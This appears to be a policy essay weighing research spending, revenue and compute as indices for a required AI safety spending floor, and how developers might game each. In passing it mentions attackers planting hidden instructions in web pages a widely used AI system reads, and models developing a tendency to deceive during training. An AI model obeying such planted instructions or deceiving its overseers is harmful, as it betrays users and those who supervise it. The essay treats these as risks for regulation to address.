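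Anthropic would have a good reason not to do this. On the same figures, it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and the change would reduce that to 80 cents. Investors care about this margin because it indicates how profitable the company could become as it grows. They would probably care far more about that drop than about saving $45 million. A listed developer therefore has some incentive to overstate its research costs, which works against gaming. A private developer faces less of this pressure.

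Prices can also move the index when nobody is gaming it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. Total compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter was $9.86 billion, according to Sacra. If the premium on the $5 billion of short-term compute was 50% (an invented figure), the same computing on long contracts would have reduced the total by about $1.7 billion, or 17%. A floor that followed this spending would have risen partly because Anthropic had bought too little capacity in advance.

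Spending has an advantage in timing because a developer pays for a training run before it has the model. Contracts show planned spending even earlier. Anthropic links its recent margins to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its amended filing of November 10 disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, a year of compute and infrastructure would cost about $39 billion. A regulator with access to the contracts could see a large increase coming but could not tell how much of it was for research.

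A rule based on last year's accounts loses this advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording also covers planned spending, which suggests that a developer could owe safety work on its planned budget and then adjust for actual spending at the end of the year, as people do with estimated income tax.

### A laboratory inside a conglomerate

Google DeepMind is a much harder case because its parent company, Alphabet, gave only a single research and development total in its annual report for 2024. That total was about $49 billion and covered phones, search, cloud software and self-driving cars as well as AI models. A 5% rate on it would produce a floor of about $2.5 billion, much of it based on work unrelated to frontier AI.

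If the rule applied only to AI research, Alphabet would have to estimate how much of its research spending went to AI. It would need to decide how to treat an engineer who designs chips for both cloud customers and DeepMind, or a search researcher who spends a few months improving a Gemini model. Shareholders would have little reason to care about these decisions, because moving costs between the AI laboratory and the search business wouldn't change Alphabet's total research expense.

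Internal prices also make research spending hard to compare across companies. Anthropic rents Google's TPU chips at a price that presumably includes a profit for the supplier, while Google's own researchers can use the same chips at cost. If an hour on a chip costs Google $1 to provide and outsiders pay $1.50, Google would record a third less research expense than Anthropic for identical work. A regulator could require companies to use market prices, as tax authorities already do for transactions between related companies, but companies and governments have spent decades in court over what that requirement means.

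### Under-reporting and real cuts

If a developer cancels a $1 billion training run, a safety floor of 5% of R&D spending falls by $50 million. The risk has probably fallen too, so the developer hasn't gamed the index.

If the training run goes ahead and the developer moves its cost to another line in the accounts, the floor falls by the same $50 million but the risk does not change. An auditor can often tell a reclassified run from a cancelled one by looking at total costs, because cancelling a run eventually reduces spending on chips and electricity, while reclassifying it leaves the total unchanged. The regulator should ask for total compute and payroll costs as well as research expense, and for an explanation whenever the research share drops.

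A developer could cut its own research and buy a startup that had already done similar work. Under US accounting rules, the buyer of a business records the acquired company's unfinished research as an asset instead of an immediate expense, so the developer's reported research spending would fall while its capabilities grew.

A real cut in spending may also leave the risk as high as before if research becomes cheaper. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research may advance its models faster than it can develop safety measures, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports. Rijo found a more specific warning in the amended version, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If AI agents start to replace expensive researchers, a developer could spend less and advance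 faster, so the floor would fall when it should rise.

The main form of evasion Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is a developer dividing its research among several companies to keep each below the trigger. They argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They also think bad-faith attempts would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

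This argument is convincing for a trigger, because a developer with a $10 billion research budget would have to hide more than $9 billion to get below the $1 billion threshold. It is less convincing for an index, because hiding even $300 million saves money and could pass for an ordinary accounting disagreement. Treating related companies as one also doesn't prevent a single company from misclassifying its own costs.

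Counting safety research in the index stops a developer from lowering its floor by relabelling ordinary research as safety research. If the index excluded safety research, relabelling $100 million of ordinary research would lower a 5% floor by $5 million, and the relabelled work would also count towards meeting the floor. Relabelling can still help the developer comply in this second way when the index is total research.

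### Relabelled research in China

The best evidence on how companies manipulate reported research spending comes from a Chinese tax break. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that cut qualifying companies' income tax rate from 25% to 15%. To qualify from 2008, small companies had to report research spending of at least 6% of sales, medium-sized companies 4% and large companies 3%.

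Using tax records, the economists compared the number of companies at each level of research spending with the smooth pattern they would expect without the tax break. Fewer companies than expected were just below the thresholds, and more were at or just above them. Some had really increased their research. To find out how many had only relabelled other costs as research, they looked at other administrative expenses, because Chinese accounts list research under the same heading. These expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds, as they would if companies were relabelling office costs.

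The economists then fitted a model in which real research raises a company's later productivity and relabelling doesn't. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

The Chinese companies gained by calling other expenses research, whereas an AI developer under a safety floor would gain by calling research something else. The study shows that companies can relabel a large amount of spending when it pays, but 24.2% isn't a forecast for AI developers, because their reward would be much smaller. A medium-sized Chinese company with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million could relabel 1 million yuan to lift its reported research from 3% to 4% of sales. This would save it 1 million yuan in tax, or one yuan for each yuan relabelled. An AI developer under a 5% floor would save at most five cents for each dollar of research it hid.

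Relabelling would be harder to detect, though. The Chinese relabelling was visible because it happened at known thresholds. Under a floor that rises continuously, every developer has the same small incentive to relabel at every level of spending, so investigators would have no threshold to check for a jump. They would have to look for a sudden shift over time instead, such as a fall in the research share of compute just after the law took effect. With fewer than a dozen developers, all changing quickly, such a shift would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary business decisions.

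The federal research tax credit might discourage developers from underreporting research spending, since it rewards American companies for reporting more. A developer that reported a high figure to the tax authority and a low one to the safety regulator would have to explain the difference. This would work best if both agencies used the same definition of research spending, which would mean giving up Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower one.

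### A developer's own past as the index

A regulator could avoid measuring total research spending by comparing each developer's safety spending with what it spent the year before. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security and responsible development. Its "maintenance of effort" condition limits the credit to developers that spend more than they did the previous year. The credit is voluntary, so a developer that falls short doesn't get the credit but breaks no law.

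The condition doesn't specify whether the 25% credit applies to all of a developer's spending or only to the increase. Haykel's example in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation, applies the 25% to a developer's whole $40 million investment but doesn't give its spending for the year before. If the whole amount qualifies, a developer that spent $39.9 million last year gets a $10 million credit for spending $100,000 more this year, and nothing if it spends $100,000 less. If only the increase qualifies, the same additional $100,000 earns a credit of $25,000. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would be worth only $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate, whereas a normal tax credit would reduce the developer's tax bill by the full $10 million.

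Turned into a safety floor, the idea becomes:

Fₜ = (1 + g) × Sₜ₋₁

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the developer's safety spending last year and g is the increase the rule requires. The regulator now needs to know only what counts as safety work, not what counts as research in general. But ARI's list of safety work is long and includes data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which a developer could stretch to cover a lot of product design. ARI would require developers to publish their findings, so outsiders could judge at least some of the work.

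The greater weakness is that low spending in the year before the rule begins reduces a developer's obligations for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose g is 10% and a developer would normally spend $100 million in that year. If it spends $70 million instead, its floors over the next five years add up to $470 million rather than $672 million, so a single cut of $30 million reduces its obligations by about $200 million. A competitor that had always taken safety seriously would start from a higher base and have to spend more every year.

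The same mechanism discourages extra safety spending later on. Under the floor, a developer that spends an extra $50 million on a one-off safety project has to match the higher total the following year, and then exceed it. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Under ARI's credit, a developer could gain by alternating between low and high spending. A developer that spends $40 million every year gets nothing because it never exceeds its previous year, while one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million spends the same on average and qualifies every second year.

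Calculating the base as an average of several past years would make it less profitable for developers to alternate between high and low spending. Setting the initial base from years before anyone had proposed the rule would stop developers from lowering it on purpose, but a developer that had neglected safety in those years would still keep its low base.

A modest annual increase, such as 10%, would also fall far behind the industry. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* describes much faster growth at one developer. The rule could instead forbid developers from reducing the share of their research spending that goes to safety, so that the required amount grew with the budget. But then the regulator would need to measure total research spending after all.

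## Revenue as the index

Revenue avoids one of the main problems with research spending, which is deciding what counts as research. Companies report revenue on the first line of the income statement. The American and international revenue standards (ASC 606 and IFRS 15) are nearly identical, so developers in San Francisco and Paris would record most sales the same way.

### The case for revenue

An independent auditor checks the annual revenue figure, and a developer that wants to sell shares has strong reasons not to understate it. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is about $22 for every dollar of annual revenue.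 Under a 5% floor, hiding a dollar of revenue would save five cents, and few finance directors would risk $22 of valuation for that, though investors might forgive a change that was plainly only bookkeeping. The public disputes so far have been about overstatement. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of inflating its headline numbers.

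Revenue also seems a fair measure of what a company can afford, since a floor tied to revenue is low for a startup with few customers.

Revenue has some connection with risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank. If hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on one system, an attacker who plants hidden instructions in web pages it reads could disrupt all of them at once, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities of its own. More customers mean more people exposed to such a failure. Revenue also mostly reflects a developer's current models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its revenue for the quarter ending that month.

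Revenue is a crude measure of how many people are exposed, though. If a developer cuts its prices by 90% and customers use its models ten times as much, revenue stays the same while exposure grows tenfold. People who use a free version add nothing to revenue. Five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Any of them might be passing Claude on to millions of its own users. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to report how many tokens (small pieces of text or other data) their models process for customers, much as American oil producers must report their output as well as their prices. A regulator interested in exposure could use that count directly.

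Audited revenue figures also arrive late. If Anthropic's floor for 2026 had been 5% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the floor would have been $230 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 5% of which is $1.66 billion. The nine-month figures were unaudited, and the first audited annual accounts that Anthropic published included those for 2025. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so a regulator would have to demand accounts that OpenAI doesn't yet publish.

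"Run-rate revenue" is a faster measure. Anthropic calculates it as 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees plus 12 times monthly subscription fees. But it isn't revenue under accounting standards, and it varies around the holidays. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), it also includes money from customers whom Anthropic later cuts off for breaking its usage policy. Investors may dislike including those customers, but a safety regulator should probably want them in the index.

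Such fast growth is hard to forecast, so revenue must correlate more strongly with the safety need to be a better basis for obligations than a fixed floor. Suppose legislators think a developer's revenue is equally likely to be $10 billion or $90 billion. Its coefficient of variation is then 0.8. If the safety need has a coefficient of variation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, revenue beats a fixed floor only if its correlation with the need is above 0.67.

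### Risks before revenue

Much of the danger from a model can arise before anyone buys it. A revenue floor would have required little of Anthropic in its early years. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports 2024 revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, which imply costs of about $3.4 billion. The table applies a 5% floor to the company's published figures.

| Period | Revenue | Implied operating costs | Floor at 5% of revenue | Floor as a share of costs |
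|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.4 billion | $19 million | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.7 billion | $230 million | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $17.0 billion | $815 million | 4.8% |

In two years, the floor became about eight times as large relative to Anthropic's costs. Some of that increase may be justified, because Anthropic's models had become more capable and far more people were using them. But much of it only reflects customers starting to pay for work Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was also below the $500 million at which California's heavier duties now begin.

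A developer may never sell its most dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. It would probably record the profits as investment gains rather than sales revenue. They also expect some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to appear during training, before the model has customers.

Indexing to revenue can also reduce a developer's obligations when it acts cautiously. Sexton reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted their best models for cyberattack and defence to selected companies and organisations. A developer that holds a model back for six months gives up revenue and therefore owes less safety work, just when it may have its most dangerous model yet. Restricting access does reduce misuse by customers, which might seem to justify a lower floor, but it does not prevent a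 foreign government from stealing the model or stop the model from causing harm inside the laboratory.

Some developers raise large sums before they have a product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. By September it had raised $1 billion, but a minimum for safety spending set at any percentage of its revenue would have been zero.

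Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a similar problem. DeepSeek, whose V4 is on Sexton's list of seven frontier models, publishes its weights, so other companies can host its models and keep what their customers pay. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A regulator could apply the floor to the hosts' revenue, but hosts can do little about how the model was trained, and people who run it on their own machines generate no revenue for anyone.

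### When a sale becomes revenue

Under ASC 606, a company records revenue as it delivers what it promised, in the amount it expects to receive. If another company is involved in the sale, accountants must decide which one is the principal, the company that controls the product before the customer gets it. They consider who is responsible for delivering the product, who bears the loss if it goes unsold and who sets the price. The principal records the full price as revenue and its partner's share as an expense, while an agent records only its commission.

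Whether revenue includes a reseller's fee matters for AI because cloud companies sell so many of the models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in these sales, so it records the whole price as revenue, including the fee.

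OpenAI uses both methods. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue but reports the figure before that deduction. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal and records only its own 20% share. With a 5% floor, sales of $100 would have these results:

| Sale of $100 | Revenue the developer records | Floor at 5% |
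|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sells directly and pays Microsoft $20 | $100 | $5 |
| Microsoft sells an OpenAI model on Azure and pays OpenAI $20 | $20 | $1 |
| Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude and keeps a fee | $100 | $5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI may both be following the accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about how to report revenue, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A safety floor tied to revenue would give companies a new reason to prefer the method that produces the lower figure.

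The sums involved are large but uncertain. Someone familiar with OpenAI's figures told Semafor that counting partner sales in full would add as much as $8 billion to its annualized revenue, almost a third of the roughly $25 billion in The Decoder's report. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by only 6% to 10% if it deducted its partners' share, but Anthropic's accounts suggest the drop could be larger. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes the company as saying that partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase equals about 17% of its revenue for the period. Some of those fees may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies, or related to sales that Anthropic would still record at full price. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each cloud company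 or earns through it.

A safety rule could avoid this problem by counting what the final customer pays to use a developer's models, whoever sends the bill. Each $100 sale in the table would then produce the same $5 floor. Microsoft would have to tell OpenAI or the regulator how much it sold, and the rule would have to assign each sale to one company so that Microsoft and OpenAI didn't both owe safety work for it.

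### Moving revenue elsewhere

A developer can also lower its reported revenue by selling through a sister company. If it licenses its model to the sister company for $200 million a year, and the sister company sells access for $2 billion, a 5% floor based on the developer's revenue alone would be $10 million instead of $100 million. Using consolidated accounts solves this for companies under common control, because those accounts leave out internal payments and count only the $2 billion from outside customers. It doesn't help if the seller is a partner that the developer influences but doesn't control.

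A developer that also sells to its supplier has a subtler way to lower its floor. Anthropic describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". If a developer charged such a partner $1 billion less for its models, and the partner charged the developer $1 billion less for compute, the developer's profit would be the same but its floor would fall by $50 million. An auditor should object if the two discounts are part of one deal, but the link would be as hard to prove as it is with an investor's cheap compute.

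Deferring revenue would delay a developer's safety obligations but not remove them. A customer might pay $1.2 billion in December for a year's use of a model, and the developer would record nearly all of it the following year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that the timing of much of Anthropic's revenue depends on when customers use what they have bought. A developer could therefore postpone its obligations by encouraging customers to prepay and use the service later. The regulator could count cash billed instead, but then a developer would have a reason to delay its invoices.

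Bundling can make AI revenue disappear. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its $30-a-month office suite and raises the price to $36. Accountants split a bundled price in proportion to what each part would cost by itself. If the company estimates that the assistant alone would sell for $12, its AI revenue is $10.29 a month per customer. If it estimates $3, its AI revenue is $3.27. With 10 million customers, a floor of 5% of AI revenue would be $62 million a year on the higher estimate and $20 million on the lower one. If the company argues that the assistant is a feature of the suite, it has no separate AI revenue. A search engine that uses AI to write its answers and earns its money from advertising would also have none.

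Counting the company's worldwide revenue from every product, as the FRONTIER Act does for its revenue trigger, prevents this. But using total revenue as the index would create enormous obligations for conglomerates. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, most of it from advertising, so a 5% floor would be $17.5 billion, more than a third of its research and development spending that year. A rate low enough to suit Alphabet would require very little of a company that sells only AI.

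Alphabet can move revenue between AI and search without changing its total, just as it can move research costs, so the incentive to report high revenue does little to keep its AI figure accurate. AI-only revenue is therefore hardest to trust at the companies where regulators would most need it.

### The medical loss ratio

The closest working example of a spending floor tied to revenue is in American health insurance. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and quality improvement in the individual and small-group markets, and at least 85% in the large-group market. The share they spend is called the medical loss ratio (MLR):

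MLR = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

Suppose an insurer in the individual market collects $110 million in premiums and pays $10 million in taxes and fees, leaving $100 million. If it spends $72 million on claims and $3 million on quality improvement, its ratio is 75%. That is five points below the 80% minimum, so it must refund 5% of the $100 million, or $5 million, to its customers. Regulators calculate the ratio separately for each state and market, generally over three years. They add a few points for small insurers, because a handful of very sick customers can change their ratios a great deal.

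Congress hoped the rule would lower premiums, but the rule gave insurers little reason to cut them. If the insurer in the example pays the $5 million refund, it has $20 million left for overheads and profit. It has the same amount left if it lets medical claims rise by $5 million. It may prefer this to paying refunds, since it can bargain less hard with hospitals and refuse fewer treatments. If it cuts premiums until the ratio reaches 80%, it has only $18.75 million left, unless the lower price attracts more customers.

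Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers whose ratios had been below the new minimum with insurers that already met it, before and after the rule took effect. Medical claims rose nearly one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum, so an insurer five points short made up almost the whole gap by spending more on claims. Claims rose 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums didn't fall.

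Insurers did spend what the rule required, which is mildly encouraging for a safety floor, since its purpose is to raise spending. But higher spending doesn't show whether patients received more care or hospitals charged more for the same care. Some insurers also stretched the definitions. In a 2022 rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services described insurers that had counted overheads such as office rent and marketing as quality improvement. Others had tried to avoid refunds by paying doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to quality.

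An AI developer required to spend a minimum share of its revenue on safety could meet the requirement by paying more for the same work. Suppose it must spend $500 million, and its safety teams need 100 million hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, the chips cost $300 million, so the developer must spend another $200 million on safety work. At $5 an hour, the same chip time costs $500 million, and the developer meets the requirement without doing any additional work.

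If the extra $200 million goes to a supplier with which the developer has no other business, the developer loses the money and might as well have spent it on something useful. Paying an inflated price makes sense if the money comes back. A cloud company that charges $5 for safety work could offer the developer a discount on chips for training, or the developer could own part of the supplier. Similarly, an insurer that owns clinics can pay them high prices and count the payments as claims. The developer could also give large raises to safety researchers it already feared losing to competitors.

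A regulator could convert the dollar amount of a safety spending requirement into chip-hours or staff time at published prices. The developer would then owe a set number of hours and couldn't meet the requirement by overpaying for fewer. The developer could still fill the hours with pointless experiments, so somebody would have to judge the work itself.

Insurance premiums and medical costs move together because people buy insurance to pay for care. People who buy access to Claude or ChatGPT are paying for what the model can do, and nothing in the transaction connects the price to the safety work the model needs. So the insurance study is evidence of how companies comply with a revenue floor, but it gives no reason to think that revenue tracks risk.

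### Who can pay

Revenue works badly in the AI industry even as a measure of who can pay. Its supporters could reasonably propose using it only for that purpose and identifying dangerous developers in some other way, but a developer's revenue can be far smaller than the money it has available. Muppidi and Hirsch report that by mid-2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly draw on, about eight times its revenue for the previous six months. In 2024 it paid $3.4 billion in costs on revenue of only $386 million. A developer that can raise billions of dollars to train models can presumably raise 5% more for safety.

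Revenue can also overstate what a company can afford. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a 4% profit margin earns $40 million, so a floor of 5% of revenue, or $50 million, would exceed its entire profit. This could easily happen to a business that adds a little software to another developer's model and resells it. Research spending or money raised from investors would usually be a better guide to what a frontier developer can afford.

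The reply is more convincing for a shared fund than for each developer's own safety floor. Suppose one developer has $20 billion in revenue and fairly modest models, while another has no revenue and a very dangerous model. A 1% levy on revenue would raise $200 million from the first developer, and a public testing body could spend most of it on the second developer's model, based on an assessment of risk. The first developer would have good reason to complain about subsidising a competitor. The levy also couldn't replace all of the second developer's own safety work, because an outside body can test a model but can't run security at the laboratory that built it.

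## Compute as the index

Chips do the same calculations whether a developer buys them, rents them at a premium or gets them cheaply from an investor. A compute index would therefore avoid most of the price effects that distort research spending and revenue. However, "compute" can refer to several quantities, and a safety floor would behave very differently depending on which one it followed.

### One model, a year's research, or every chip

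*Training compute* is the computing used to train a single model. *Research compute* is all the computing a developer uses for research and development in a period, including failed experiments and the work of AI agents that help with research. *Total compute* is all the computing capacity the developer owns or rents, including idle chips and chips that serve customers. People usually count training compute in FLOP, and the other two in chip-hours or in "H100 equivalents", meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same work.

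Training compute is most relevant to what a single model can do, such as help a user break into a network, because models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Research compute is a better guide to how fast a developer is advancing. It also reflects how much AI the developer uses internally, where a misbehaving agent could do damage before any customer sees the model. Total compute limits how many copies of a model a developer can run at once, and how far it could expand its research at short notice by diverting chips from serving customers.

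Take an invented developer with a million H100 equivalents. It uses 600,000 to serve customers and 400,000 for research, and the final training run of its largest new model takes up an average of 50,000 over the year. A regulator could set a safety floor of 20,000 H100 equivalents at 40% of that model's training compute, 5% of research compute or 2% of total compute. The three floors start out equal but soon diverge:

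| What the developer does next year | Floor at 40% of largest model's training compute | Floor at 5% of research compute | Floor at 2% of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Doubles its largest training run and does fewer experiments | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Trains ten small models instead of a large one | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Moves 200,000 chips from customers to research | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
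| Adds 500,000 chips to serve customers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

Moving 200,000 chips into research is probably the most worrying change in the table, and only the research floor changes as a result. The floor tied to training compute falls by 90% if the developer trains many small models instead of one large one, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small models could together be as dangerous. It would fall to zero in a year without a new model. Training compute is therefore better suited to a one-off duty, such as a set amount of testing before each release, than to a yearly floor. Total compute seems the natural index for misuse monitoring, since that work grows with the number of customers.

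### Counting a training run

There is no agreed way to measure training compute, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The EU AI Act's broader definition includes fine-tuning, the production of artificial training data and anything else a developer does before release to make the model more capable.

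The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its own recommendations in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* accepts two methods. The first puts the model's design into a formula. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would then need:

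6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The second method multiplies the time the chips were in use by their maximum speed. If the same run took 30,000 chips 100 days, and each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, this method would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than twice the formula's result because chips never run at full speed for long. Either figure puts the model above a trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP, but if the floor were indexed to training compute, the second method would more than double it. The Forum considers the formula more precise and suggests the chip method mainly for a first estimate. A rule that indexed obligations to training compute would have to prescribe one of the two methods.

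What to include matters even more. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the Forum's recommendations would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They propose counting all the computing a developer uses to make a model, whether or not it went directly into the finished product.

One disagreement is over whether to count recomputation. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Forum excludes the repeated operations because they don't make the model more capable, while Casper and his co-authors would count every operation the hardware performs. The choice matters relatively little, since even full recomputation adds only about a third to a run's compute.

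Discarded model versions can account for much more compute. The Forum excludes them from the count because the final model doesn't explicitly contain anything learned from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several models and keep the best, so training the rejected ones is part of how they get a good model. Their argument seems right to the extent that the rejected models taught the developer what to build.

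Distillation can also make a model look cheaper to develop than it was. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model V3 had learned from, and they would count the teacher. The Forum's brief doesn't mention distillation by name, but it counts models separately unless a developer has trained them together, which apparently leaves the teacher out.

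For an invented project, the two approaches give these totals:

| Work, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Amount | Forum's count | Casper and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, without recomputation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recomputation to save memory | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Discarded versions | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Teacher model | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 10 | 44 |

If this were used as an index, one approach would set the developer's floor 4.4 times as high as the other would. The Forum's allowance for approximations that change the total by less than 5% is harmless by comparison.

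The Forum's count is sometimes the higher one. If a developer combines several existing models and trains the result further, the Forum treats it as a single model and seems to include all the compute used to make it. Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that a developer downloads free from somebody else, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and anyone could have used them. They would still count anything the developer itself released within about six months of starting the project. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave most of the compute out of its count.

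They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, if the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. This makes sense for a trigger, since a developer just below the threshold might otherwise skip some tests to stay there, but less sense for an index. At a rate of 5%, 100 extra units of safety testing would raise the floor by 5 units and count as 100 units towards meeting it, so the developer would have almost no reason to limit testing even without the exemption. As with research spending, the exemption would also reward developers for relabelling other work as safety work.

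### Compute as a first filter

The best-developed arguments for using compute in AI law concern triggers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, notes that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that pattern holds, abilities that no model has yet, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, will probably appear first in the largest models. A regulator can test those few models and restrict only those found to be dangerous. Without a compute threshold, it would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which the largest companies could afford but many startups could not.

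Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer and the Institute's article (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*) support using compute because it is known early, but only to pick out models for further scrutiny. The Institute's article also calls for a way to update the threshold.

The main objection is that pretraining is no longer the only way to make a model more capable. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, owed much of its ability to spending longer on each question and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A count limited to the final pretraining run would miss both. The Institute's article describes the stages after pretraining as needing far less compute, but developers have since shifted a great deal of compute to reinforcement learning.

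Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference (answering users' questions). Reinforcement learning is easy to add, and the EU's broad definition already seems to cover it. Inference is much harder, because it depends on how many people use the model and how long they let it work. A popular but harmless model could end up with a higher count than a dangerous one that its developer keeps private. Revenue has the same problem. The essay also mentions a rule that would cover any model as capable as those above the compute line, but calls this "a bit of a fudge". To apply that rule, the regulator would have to test models' capability before it knew which ones needed testing.

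The essay is more convincing on secrecy, where it argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about having trained it. But this argument doesn't cover a developer that uses the narrowest permitted count, because that isn't lying.

Like research spending, research compute includes reinforcement learning, discarded versions and teacher models, with no need to assign them to a particular model. But it counts only inputs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes how the cost of training a model to a given performance falls over time. AI can now also speed up the research itself. METR, an independent evaluator, studied this speedup at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its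 models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

### How developers divide their compute

A regulator could also set the floor as a minimum share of a developer's compute that must go to safety, so that the amount required grows with the developer's total compute. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing the share of its compute that goes to each kind of work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It chose compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

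About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research between July 13 and 20 went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the estimates conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

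Other outlets reported the same figures differently. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* said that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring, which sounds like a share of total compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described the 12% as the share of research compute used by all AI-led research, including work unrelated to safety.

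Whether a developer complies can depend on the denominator. In the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to training, research and internal use. If chips were divided the same way that July, 6% of research compute was roughly 4% of total compute. Anthropic would then have met a 5% safety requirement based on research compute but not one based on total compute.

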